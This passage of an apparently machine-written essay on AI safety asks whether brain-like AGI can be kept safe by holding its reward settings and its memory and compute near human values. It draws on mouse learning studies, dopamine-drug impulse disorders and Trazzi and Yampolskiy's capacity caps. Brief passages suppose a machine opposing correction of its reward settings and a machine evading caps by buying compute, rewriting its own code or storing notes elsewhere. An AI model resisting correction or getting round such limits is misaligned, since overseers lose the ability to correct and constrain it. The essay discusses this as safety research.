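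ANCCR fit the mouse data better than the two other models that Burke and colleagues tried. One of those was a prediction-error model in which waiting periods can gain value. When they added the timing rule to this model by hand, it came fairly close but still needed more training time at long intervals. They object that the theory of prediction errors gives no reason to add the rule.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, describe a related experiment whose results ANCCR fails to reproduce. Their mice learned that water followed a certain smell 75% of the time. Some then also got water without any signal, and they licked less at the smell. Others got the same amount of extra water after a second smell, and they licked at the first smell as much as before. Their dopamine response to the first smell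 also fell less than in the other group. ANCCR predicts roughly the same dopamine response in both groups, and none of 21,000 combinations of its settings reproduced the difference.

A prediction-error model did reproduce the result once the researchers gave it a suitable way to represent the wait between trials. Unsignalled water gives waiting some value, so the smell is less of an improvement over waiting. If a second smell announces the extra water, waiting gains less value.

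The extra water also shortened the time between rewards, but Qian and colleagues did not measure how that time affects the speed of learning. Their result therefore challenges the explanation of the timing rule but not the rule itself. They acknowledge that prediction-error models with fixed learning settings cannot adapt to different timescales as ANCCR can, and suggest that similar flexibility might improve simpler models. For someone who wants to copy mouse or human learning, the measured relation between timing and learning may be safer to rely on than either theory that explains it.

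### From steps to seconds

A program applies its learning rate once per step, so the effect depends on how long a step lasts. Since a learner averages over about its last 1/α steps, its memory span in seconds is roughly:

memory span = step length / α

At a learning rate of 0.1, the span is 100 seconds with 10-second steps and one second with 0.1-second steps. If a developer moved the program to faster hardware and left the learning rate at its human value, the machine could still update its estimates 100 times as fast.

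Suppose the machine is judging whether someone likes its work, and each time it detects a frown it moves its estimate 10% of the way towards "dislikes it". If the person frowns for one second, a machine that checks every 10 seconds and happens to catch the frown makes one such update. A machine that checks every 0.1 seconds makes ten updates and moves 65% of the way, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65, even though all ten are based on the same frown.

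To restore the 100-second span, the designer would have to lower the learning rate to 0.001. That is far below the average in any of Eckstein's games, so a limit on the rate itself might rule out the setting that makes the machine learn at a human pace.

The timing rule in mice has the same form. If the learning rate per reward, α, grows in proportion to the time between rewards, then that time divided by α stays constant, so the mouse's memory span in seconds stays fixed while α varies twentyfold. Perhaps a limit should apply to the memory span rather than the learning rate.

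Eckstein's games suggest that people don't have a fixed span either. The box game took about ten minutes for 120 choices, or five seconds per choice, so a learning rate of 0.77 gives a span of six or seven seconds. The butterfly game took about 15 minutes, and each of the four butterflies appeared roughly every 30 seconds, so a learning rate of 0.22 gives a span of more than two minutes. The learning rates differ by a factor of 3.5, but the spans differ by a factor of about 20. This calculation is rough, and the games weren't designed to test timing. Still, converting steps to seconds makes the difference larger, presumably because players also shorten their memory when the boxes keep swapping.

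### Copying a rule instead of a number

If people have no fixed learning rate or memory span, a designer could try to copy the rule people use to adjust them. The rule would calculate a learning rate from at least the time between rewards and how often the world seems to change. Acetylcholine or serotonin may help adjust the rate in brains, but a programmer could copy the rule without knowing which. One rule might then produce 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task, and a human-like value in situations where nobody has measured people.

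According to Nautilus' *New Theory of Learning Upends the Lessons of Pavlov’s Dog* (2026), Vijay Namboodiri, who led the mouse experiments with Burke, plans to apply the findings to AI for a different reason. He thinks a model that borrowed from them could learn faster from fewer experiences. Copying this part of the brain might therefore make a machine more capable as well as more human.

A rule has its own numbers, such as the length of the memory span and how strongly it responds to change. Burke and colleagues measured the effect of timing only in mice, so the human values would have to come from new experiments, which would need to deal with noise, practice and mood as the old ones did. Measuring a rule also takes more work than measuring a single number, because each volunteer has to learn under several timings.

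The designer must also decide which rewards count. In another of Burke's experiments, mice with ten-minute pauses got chocolate milk twice between servings of sugar water. If only sugar water counted, they should have learned after 8.5 pairings, and if all rewards counted equally, after 26.8. They took 12, so the chocolate milk seems to have counted a little, perhaps because it is also sweet. A machine with dozens of drives would need a measure of how similar its rewards are. Without one, it might learn a great deal or almost nothing from a human overseer's praise, depending on whether it grouped praise with the thousands of small rewards it got for finishing tasks.

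Even a correct rule may fail outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. The mouse rule held when rewards were 30 seconds to ten minutes apart, but was wrong by a factor of almost three when they were an hour apart. A machine might get some rewards every millisecond and others once a month. The rule would make each of the frequent rewards count for almost nothing. For the monthly rewards, it would give a learning rate above 1, which would make the machine overshoot, so the programmer would have to invent a ceiling.

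The hardest choice is whether the rule should measure time in actual seconds or relative to the pace of events. *Information, certainty, and learning* concerns an older rule, under which the speed of learning depends on the ratio of the time between rewards to the length of the signal. If everything speeds up a hundredfold, that ratio stays the same and the learner needs as many pairings as before. If actual seconds matter, it needs a hundred times as many. Burke's half-rewarded mice count against the older rule, which predicts that they would need as many rewards as the others. But Burke and colleagues never shortened the tone along with the pauses, so they did not test the effect of speeding everything up. The brain's own clock may not be fixed either. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, one of the same model's internal time constants shrinks when events become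 more frequent.

The choice of clock would matter a great deal for a machine that gets through 20 years of experience in a week, as Byrnes imagines. If the timing rule ran on an ordinary clock, rewards would arrive about 1,000 times as often as in a human childhood, and each would count for about a thousandth as much. The machine would then make about a week's worth of progress in this kind of learning. If the clock sped up with the machine, the machine would make 20 years' worth. Both versions copy the same rule, and a developer who wanted quick results would choose the second.

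## Patients whose reward system is changed by dopamine drugs

Games for points show how learning settings vary among people, but not what happens to someone when part of the reward system moves far from its usual state. Doctors have unintentionally come close to testing this by prescribing drugs called dopamine agonists. The drugs treat Parkinson's disease, which slows movement and causes tremor, and restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that disturbs sleep. Some patients who take them then start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

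### What the drugs do

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, the chemical that seems to carry the brain's reward prediction errors. The body turns levodopa, the classic treatment, into dopamine. Agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole instead directly activate dopamine receptors, the proteins through which neurons detect dopamine. They act mostly on the D2 and D3 types. These types are common in the circuits that handle reward and motivation (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*).

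Parkinson's disease does most of its early damage in the upper striatum, which helps control movement, and largely spares the lower striatum, which is involved in reward. A dose that makes up for the lost dopamine in the upper part may therefore be too high for the lower part. Researchers call this the "dopamine overdose" hypothesis.

Dopamine neurons briefly pause firing when an expected reward fails to arrive. According to *Dopaminergic Medication Modulates Learning from Feedback and Error-Related Negativity in Parkinson's Disease*, agonists may also mask these pauses by keeping stimulation high, so that patients learn less from losses.

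Someone has an impulse control disorder when they repeatedly fail to resist an urge that does harm. The four usual forms are gambling, compulsive sexual behaviour, compulsive buying and binge eating, but Scanferla and Djamshidian also describe stranger cases. Some patients give away money recklessly, and others spend hours sorting objects or taking them apart without enjoying it. Police arrested one man for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he started ropinirole, and he stopped when he came off the drug.

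### How many patients develop a disorder

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 Parkinson's patients, whom they selected at random from visitors to clinics in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the work. MDedge gives the rates:

| Current disorder | Patients on an agonist | Other patients |
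|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg: 15.4% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of those not taking one.

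A single interview misses patients who have recovered from an impulse control disorder or will develop one later. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years. They estimated that 46% of the 306 patients who had no disorder at the start would develop one within five years. The estimate was 52% for those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% for those who never had. The 12% estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 5% to 30%) because only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist.

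Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) points out that younger patients are more likely both to get agonists and to have these disorders, so age may explain part of the gap. The disease by itself probably explains little of it. In *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013), 18.5% of 168 untreated patients reported at least one impulsive or compulsive symptom, compared with 20.3% of 143 healthy people. (A short questionnaire that also asks about excessive hobbies picks up much milder problems than the interviews do.)

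There is less evidence from other illnesses. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 349 studies, only 14 of them on restless legs. Estimates of how many restless legs patients had impulsive-compulsive behaviours ranged from 7% to 40%. All such figures are uncertain because some patients conceal these behaviours. In a Swiss study of compulsive sexual behaviour, relatives reported it in 55% of patients, while only 17% of patients reported it themselves.

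A designer would most like to know how the risk rises with the dose, since that might show where a limit belongs. Corvol and colleagues found that a higher average daily dose of agonist and longer treatment were each associated with higher risk, but found no strong link with levodopa. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour* (Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wider evidence is mixed. Most studies of Parkinson's patients find that larger agonist doses are riskier, but some find no such effect, and one found it for ropinirole but not for pramipexole. Nobody has found a dose below which everyone is safe.

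### After the drug stops

Corvol's team followed 30 patients with a disorder who stopped taking agonists. Half were free of the disorder after a year. The others may have needed more time, or may have kept habits that no longer depended on the drug. *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson's Disease* describes a man whose symptoms had improved but who was still gambling four hours a day three years after his doctors sharply cut his medication.

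*Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports worse outcomes, with 54% of 78 patients still having a disorder after an average of 4.4 years. However, doctors decided to stop the agonist in only 19% of them, so this mostly shows what happens when treatment continues in some form.

Some patients resist stopping a dopamine agonist, and some have withdrawal symptoms when they stop. Others become addicted to their dopamine medication, hoard it and press their doctors for more, even when it causes disabling involuntary movements. Correcting a machine's reward settings after it has been running for a while could present similar difficulties. The machine might keep goals it learned under the old settings, and those goals might give it a reason to oppose the correction.

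### What changes and what stays the same

Patients with these disorders usually do about as well on broad cognitive tests as other Parkinson's patients. In the 4.4-year study, 19% of them showed cognitive decline, compared with 37% of the other patients. This rules out general mental deterioration as the usual explanation, though it doesn't show that the disorders protect the brain, since the two groups differed in other ways. Finer tests do find some problems, for example with working memory and with learning to hold back a response. Still, a patient who hides gambling debts from his wife must be able to plan and to understand what she would think.

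This is roughly what we would expect from Byrnes's division of the brain. A change to the reward system can alter what someone pursues while leaving most of their knowledge intact, so a patient may know that the odds favor the casino and still go.

About half of the agonist users in Corvol's study were expected to go five years without developing a disorder. The risk is higher in people who are younger when the disease begins, are depressed, seek novelty or have a history of addiction. In an experiment published in 2024, patients with and without a disorder both learned to avoid risky choices before taking their medication. After taking it, only those with a disorder went back to riskier choices. The effect of changing one part of the reward system therefore depends on the person's other characteristics, which is another reason to consider the joint distribution of traits as well as their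 separate ranges.

### Learning models fitted to patients

A simple change to the update rule shows how a drug could make a bad bet look good. Instead of one learning rate, the learner has one for pleasant surprises and another for disappointments:

V ← V + α₊δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α₋δ if δ is negative

Here δ is the reward prediction error. Suppose a £1 bet pays £9 one time in ten, so that it returns 90p on average. The learner's estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward corrections balance:

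0.1 × α₊ × (9 − V) = 0.9 × α₋ × V

If the two rates are equal, V is 0.90 and the bet isn't worth £1. If the learner corrects half as strongly after losses as after wins, V is about 1.64 and the bet looks well worth £1. More experience won't fix this error, because the learner will keep giving too little weight to each new loss.

To test for such a bias, researchers compare the same patients on and off medication. *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson’s disease* describes the best-known task, in which players choose between pairs of symbols. In the easiest pair, one symbol is right 80% of the time and the other 20%. Players may learn to pick the first or to avoid the second, and researchers can tell which from their later choices. Scanferla and Djamshidian conclude that medicated patients learn better from gains than from losses, that unmedicated patients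 learn better from losses, and that the medicated pattern is stronger in patients with impulse control disorders. When researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model to susceptible patients, agonists appeared to raise the learning rate for gains.

Pooled data offer less support. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state* found only four studies that allowed a comparison of the same patients on and off medication. Together, these studies showed no significant difference in reinforcement learning, though four small studies could easily have missed one.

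Newer models locate the change elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Understanding of the Different Factors Affecting Adaptation and Flexibility*, from 2026, fitted a model of the basal ganglia (the striatum and connected areas) to 18 patients, on and off medication, and 14 other people. All of them chose between two options that paid off 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 40 choices. Of the model's background dopamine level, learning rate and amount of noise, only the dopamine level differed significantly between the patients' two states. Piray, Zeighami and colleagues (2014), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, used an actor-critic model and traced the disorders to the critic's valuing of stimuli rather than to the valuing of actions.

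Researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect. Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008), in *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, gave healthy volunteers pramipexole or a placebo. Those on pramipexole chose riskier lotteries, but parts of their reward system responded less to unexpectedly large wins. Riba and colleagues suggest that people gamble more to make up for the weaker response. Other researchers have found that agonists strengthen the prediction-error signal in the striatum of susceptible patients. If both results are right, either weakening or strengthening a reward signal could lead to gambling.

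The drug's effect also depends on who takes it. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* reports that pramipexole repaired poor learning from positive feedback in people addicted to stimulants, but did not change it in healthy volunteers. Amisulpride, which normally blocks D2 and D3 receptors, also repaired this learning in the addicted group. These experiments leave little doubt that dopamine drugs can change how people value things, but an engineer can't tell from them which number in a program corresponds to the change.

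### How far the case carries over to machines

Dopamine drugs seem to increase impulsivity even without the brain damage that these patients have. Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues describe several experiments in which pramipexole or ropinirole made healthy rats more impulsive, much as they did rats with a model of Parkinson's disease. Riba's healthy volunteers also made riskier choices, but only in a laboratory lottery, which is far less serious than ruinous gambling.

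The patients were also adults with settled values when treatment began, so part of the harm might come from the change itself. If rewards suddenly felt twice as strong, whatever the patient did next would seem better than expected, while activities he hadn't tried since would keep their old, lower estimates. A machine that had the stronger rewards from the beginning would have no old estimates to compare them with. But if this were the explanation, the trouble should fade as the patient relearns, and Corvol found more risk with longer treatment.

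Patients' settled values may also protect them. Some patients are appalled by their new urges. One man whose doctors were increasing his pramipexole adopted cats, then felt driven to kill them, and was distressed and confused by what he was doing. A brain-like AGI that started out with an unusual reward system would form its first values under that system, so it might not find such urges distressing.

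The most serious limitation is that an agonist changes several settings at once. It acts on both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex, and it may disturb movement and motivation together. It can also affect one kind of impulsive behaviour without affecting another. In one experiment on rats, slow-release ropinirole led to more premature responses but not to riskier decisions. Brain scans also link the disorders to changes in serotonin. The patients are still good evidence that goals can shift without a loss of intelligence, but they are poor evidence about the effect of changing a single setting, such as doubling one reward gain.

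### Dangerous values inside the human range

Byrnes observed in an online discussion that, even without drugs, the strengths of social drives vary hugely between neurotypical, autistic and sociopathic people, yet people in all three groups can be clever and accomplish difficult things. The other participant thought that people have fewer innate social drives than Byrnes thinks, and that status-seeking, for example, comes from a general drive to gain influence over one's surroundings. But both agreed that a capable machine could lack the circuitry for empathy.

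Autistic people show that someone can be far from average in social drives without being dangerous. But psychopathy, which overlaps with what Byrnes calls sociopathy, combines shallow emotions and a lack of remorse with a readiness to manipulate others. Prisoners with strong psychopathic traits are more likely than other prisoners to commit violent crimes after release. This finding overstates the danger from a typical person with such traits, since many never go to prison, but it shows that ordinary human variation includes dangerous values.

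The earlier calculation suggests how easily a limit based on the human range could let such a machine through. Ranges wide enough for 95% of people to pass on all 20 independent traits exclude only about the lowest 0.13% of people on each trait. Suppose, for illustration, that psychopaths are the 0.6% of people with the least sympathy. Nearly four in five of them would then be within the limit.

### Aiming for a narrower part of the range

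Designers could reply that they would aim for the part of the human range where people behave well, not pick a value from it at random, just as parents choose a babysitter they trust rather than just any human. This is a good reply. Kind people are as human as cruel ones, so the designers would keep the advantage of familiarity, and they would also have room for mistakes.

How much room to leave above the dangerous values depends on how accurately designers can set the drive. Suppose sympathy follows a bell curve and the lowest 0.6% of values are dangerous, which puts the boundary about 2.5 standard deviations below the human average. A designer aims one standard deviation above the average. If the designer's typical error is also one standard deviation, the machine has about one chance in 4,500 of ending up in the dangerous range, compared with 0.6% for a person picked at random. If the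 typical error is two standard deviations, the chance is about 4%, more than six times that of a random person. Nobody knows the size of the error for sympathy, because nobody has measured the gain even in people.

A mistake in a machine's settings would also affect every copy of it. If 0.6% of people are psychopaths, a firm that hires 1,000 people at random gets about six, and the other 994 may notice them. If the firm runs 1,000 copies of one machine instead, either all of them are psychopaths or none are.

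The designer also needs evidence that people in the chosen part of the range behave well, and there is less of it when the target is narrower. Suppose the target is the top tenth of people for compassion and the bottom tenth for both spite and interest in status. If these traits were independent, one person in 1,000 would qualify, and a study would have to screen 100,000 volunteers to find 100 of them. More people might qualify in practice, since compassionate people may well be less spiteful. But even those 100 would have shown only how they behave with ordinary human power. As in the earlier example of the unwanted drug, that may be a poor guide to how a more powerful machine would behave.

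Finally, the machine's settings have to stay within the target range after it starts running. Many of the patients who became compulsive gamblers had probably been well within any sensible range before treatment, and their doctors meant only to help them move. An update meant to fix one fault in a machine could likewise shift its motives, and the history of these drugs suggests that people might be slow to notice. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* reports that the first published report linking the newer agonists to these disorders came several years after the drugs were introduced.

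## Trazzi and Yampolskiy's human limits on memory and computing

A machine's memory and speed look like the easiest settings to hold to human levels because engineers already measure them in bits and operations per second, whereas a reward gain has no agreed unit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy made the most explicit proposal for doing so in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) and revised it in *Artificial Stupidity* (2020).

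"Artificial stupidity" means deliberately making a program worse at something so that it seems more human. Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that a computer would have to make some arithmetic mistakes to pass for a person. Video game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot to give the player a chance. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use artificial stupidity for safety. They reasoned that an AGI with no more memory and computing power than a person would be less likely to become a superintelligence that people could not control. They considered an AGI made of neural networks that imitate the parts of the brain, which is close to brain-like AGI. They set other designs aside because it is hard to say what a human limit would mean for a machine that computes in a very different way.

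### Their estimates and limits

| Quantity | Estimate for people | Recommended limit for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses (connections between neurons) | about 10¹⁴ | none |
| Long-term memory | at most 10¹⁵ bits | about 10⁷ bits (10 Mb); over 10 Gb is "unsafe" |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | two or three pointers to items in long-term memory |
| Computing | at most 10¹⁷ operations per second | no figure of its own |
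| Time to process a complex image | up to 100 milliseconds | an artificial delay that depends on the image |
| Clock speed | neurons fire at most about 200 times per second | none, because brains do far more in parallel |

They would also slow the machine's decisions according to Hick's law, the finding that people's decision time grows in proportion to the information in the choice. Choosing among eight equally likely options involves three bits of information, compared with one bit for two options, so the machine would have to wait longer when it had eight. DeepMind tried a related speed limit in AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

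The estimates are less firm than they look in a table. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the number of synapses at 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2018 and 10¹⁴ in 2020. They gave the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power as 100 million instructions per second in 2018 and 100 trillion in 2020. A rule based on the 2018 computing figure would have limited machines to a millionth of the 2020 figure.

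### Why the storage limit is so low

The recommended 10⁷ bits is 100 million times smaller than the human estimate and would hold about 200,000 words of plain text. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI might organise its knowledge much more concisely than a brain does. They don't think vision would need much storage either, since a picture of 75 by 50 pixels is enough to recognise George W. Bush. The upper figure of 10 Gb is based on the size of Wikipedia, whose compressed English text takes up about 12 Gb. A machine with that much storage could keep nearly the whole encyclopedia permanently available, which they consider a form of superintelligence.

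The lower figure comes from Turing, who gave 10⁷ bits as what the technology of 1950 could already supply, not as enough to imitate a person in conversation. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits for that. He also predicted only modest success, with an average questioner having no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight limits.

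Some people's memories may already be near the 10 Gb limit that Trazzi and Yampolskiy call unsafe. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes discusses Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes puts this at perhaps 3 gigabytes, or 24 gigabits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy are not consistent about the unit, so Byrnes's figure is more than twice the limit if "Gb" means gigabits, but about a third of it if "Gb" means gigabytes.

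A machine with 10⁷ bits of memory would have far less than any person has ever had, so Byrnes's easy argument for safety would not apply to it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want a machine too weak to do much harm whatever its motives, whereas keeping settings within human ranges is supposed to make a machine's motives predictable.

### Why counting operations is not enough

Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a machine could perform fewer operations per second than a brain and still outthink it. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, so the brain may not use the most efficient methods. For example, Byrnes thinks a network with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers can play chess better than any person. A honeybee's brain, by comparison, has about a billion synapses.

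The same job can also take very different numbers of operations on the same computer. Byrnes compares multiplying two numbers on a laptop with using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower. He also mentions a programmer who tried to emulate a 1990 games console perfectly. The console's processor ran at about 3 megahertz, but the emulator strained a 3,000-megahertz computer. Less exact emulators played the same games on 25-megahertz computers.

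Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that designers must also specify the machine's algorithms and structure precisely to tell whether it performs each task more slowly than a person. But designers who could do that would already understand the machine very well, and a cap is most useful to designers who lack that understanding.

### How many neurons and synapses people have

Trazzi and Yampolskiy started from 100 billion neurons, a round figure that has no clear source. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, examined the figure of 86 billion that has replaced it, and found that it comes from the brains of four men. He worked out from the published average and spread that the four counts must have been 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the margin of error on the average is large:

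3.18 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 13 billion

Here 8.1 billion is the standard deviation, 4 is the number of brains, and 3.18 is the multiplier that gives 95% confidence with four measurements. The true average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

Another team used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found 62 to 72 billion neurons. The two sets of results don't overlap, and nobody knows why. Age might explain it, or one team might have made a systematic error. Brain weight would be a poor substitute for counting neurons, since the second heaviest of the women's brains had the fewest.

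*The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, which found 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion neurons in the cortex alone. In each study, the person with the most neurons had 2 to 2.5 times as many as the person with the fewest. That difference is less than half an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what each neuron contributes.

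Estimates of the number of synapses range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Byrnes prefers the lower figure, partly because many neurons have fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex.

### How much a synapse stores

Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume one bit per synapse, though they mention that some synapses may store more. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) tried to measure how much a synapse can store. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a piece of rat hippocampus about six thousandths of a millimetre across, and looked for pairs of synapses that one neuron's fibre had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have the same history of activity, so learning should have made them equally strong. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

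In 17 pairs, including some from two other rats, the sizes typically varied by only about 8%. The largest synapses had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, so about 26 sizes could be distinguished, equivalent to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). The work is careful, but 17 pairs of rat synapses are a small basis for a human limit. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, analysed published measurements from several mammals, including people, and found only 2 to 3 bits in the volume and surface area of each synapse's receiving side. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) misreports Bartol's result as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits.

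A brain can recall less information from a synapse than the synapse's number of states implies. *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) gives a maximum of 0.69 bits per synapse for a model network that must reproduce stored patterns. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* estimates about one bit per synapse, after dividing 5 to 10 bits by ten to allow for redundancy.

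Describing a synapse fully in a computer takes many more bits. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) estimates about 50, including 20 to identify the neuron that sends the signal. According to *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks* (2021), the brain simulator NEST uses 88 bits, 64 for the synapse's strength and 24 for the signal's delay.

Byrnes's estimate is by far the lowest, at 0.001 bits per synapse. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in language models, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. He thinks GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes and would still hold 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person would then have about 1 gigabyte of it, and the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10¹¹ bits. As a check, he notes that this equals storing 100 bits per second for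 25 years, which seems like rather a lot to him.

In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Peek. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain stores with its capacity to store information. One commenter on his post thinks capacity is the more relevant number, because a brain may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them.

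The estimates range from 0.001 to 88 bits per synapse, nearly five orders of magnitude, mainly because they measure different things: knowledge after compression, patterns that a network can recall, sizes that a microscope can distinguish, or everything a simulator must keep in memory. Little of the spread comes from differences between people.

### How much computing matches a brain

Engineers usually measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second. Carlsmith estimated the brain's equivalent in a report for Open Philanthropy. He started from the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and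 put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ operations per second is a very conservative upper bound, because he thinks there are at most 10¹⁴ signals per second and each needs about one operation. He would lower this by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons, though he acknowledges that he doesn't justify this factor. A high-end graphics card already on sale in January 2023 performs almost 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming computer with that card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once programmers had spent a few years making the software efficient.

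If he is right, a cap at Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 10¹⁷ operations per second would allow a machine at least 1,000 times the computing it needs to match a person. It could use the surplus to think faster or to run many copies of itself.

Estimates are much higher for a machine that copies the brain's biology. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the requirement at 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail the copy includes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful copy needs. It also names memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain. Even for one neuron, the amount of computation depends heavily on the model. *Energetics of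 the brain and AI* (2016) compares a model that tracks the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, which needs about 1,200 operations per step, with a simpler one that needs 13.

Estimates of the computing needed to do what the brain does therefore span about three orders of magnitude, from Byrnes's 10¹⁴ to Bostrom's older 10¹⁷. Estimates for copying how the brain does it span about seven, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. Brain-like AGI is closer to the first case because it does not need to simulate individual neurons.

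### Converting weights to synapses

A regulator could try to avoid these uncertainties by allowing a machine no more weights than a person has synapses. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit in an artificial neural network affects another. They resemble synapses and store what the network has learned.

A computer engineer commenting on Byrnes's post defends this one-to-one match. A signal reaching a synapse changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, much as an artificial network multiplies a signal by a weight and adds the result to a total. At one byte per synapse, the 68 trillion synapses he counts would need 68 terabytes.

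Byrnes disagrees. He cites a model in which the synapses on a neuron's branches perform only simple logic, and he guesses that a programmer could replace a cluster of 100 neurons with one unit of code. He also points out that a synapse both stores information and calculates with it. If the brain uses one piece of knowledge in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to store it, while a computer can store one weight and fetch it 1,000 times.

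Image-recognition programs already reuse weights this way. Suppose a program detects edges by applying the same 25 weights at 100,000 places in a picture. The visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately for each small patch of the visual field, so at 25 synapses per patch it would need 2.5 million synapses to do the same. Byrnes doesn't have an equally clear example for the rest of the cortex.

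One weight might also represent only part of a synapse. A weight often takes 8 bits, and NEST needs 88 bits for each synapse, so a faithful copy of one synapse would take as much space as 11 such weights.

Now suppose that the cap is 10¹⁴ synapses and a developer builds a machine with 10¹⁴ weights of 8 bits each:

| Conversion | Machine's size in synapses | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weights = 1 synapse | 9 × 10¹² | about a tenth |
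| 1 weight = 1 synapse | 10¹⁴ | exactly at the cap |
| 1 weight = 1,000 synapses | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 times over |

Every row describes the same machine. Even an inspector who counted its weights perfectly would not know whether it complied without knowing which conversion applied, and the developer would have an obvious reason to prefer the first one.

Counting operations has a similar problem. Most pairs of neurons in the brain are not connected, and most synapses are quiet at any moment, but graphics chips are fastest when they multiply complete grids of numbers, including the zeros that stand for missing connections. Another commenter calculates that such a chip would have to update 10¹⁵ grid entries 100 times per second to reproduce the brain's 10¹⁴ signals per second. That is 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times the number of signals, and the extra operations would not improve the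 system's thinking.

### Capacity compared with a reward gain

Capacity is easier to limit than a reward gain but harder to set at a human value. A developer can rescale a machine's gains without changing its behaviour, but no rescaling lets a machine store more bits than its memory holds. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that a cap does little if the machine can buy computing power online or redesign itself, and they would forbid it to change its own code. The machine could also keep notes on another computer. People do the same with phones and libraries, so someone would have to decide whether a human-sized memory includes those too.

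For sympathy, researchers could at least aim for a ratio measured in people, like the one between the two payments to avoid a shock. But no experiment on people could show how many weights equal a synapse, because that depends on the machine's software. Developers would have to build machines of several sizes and find which size learns about as well as a person. The limit would then be on ability rather than size, and they would have to repeat the comparison whenever someone improved the algorithm.

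A cautious designer could instead use the lowest estimates, about 10¹¹ bits and 10¹⁴ operations per second. These limits would allow a roughly human machine if Byrnes is right. But if the computer engineer is right, the machine would have about 1/5,000 of the memory it needs and probably wouldn't work, and its developers would press for a higher cap.

### What a cap on size says about motives

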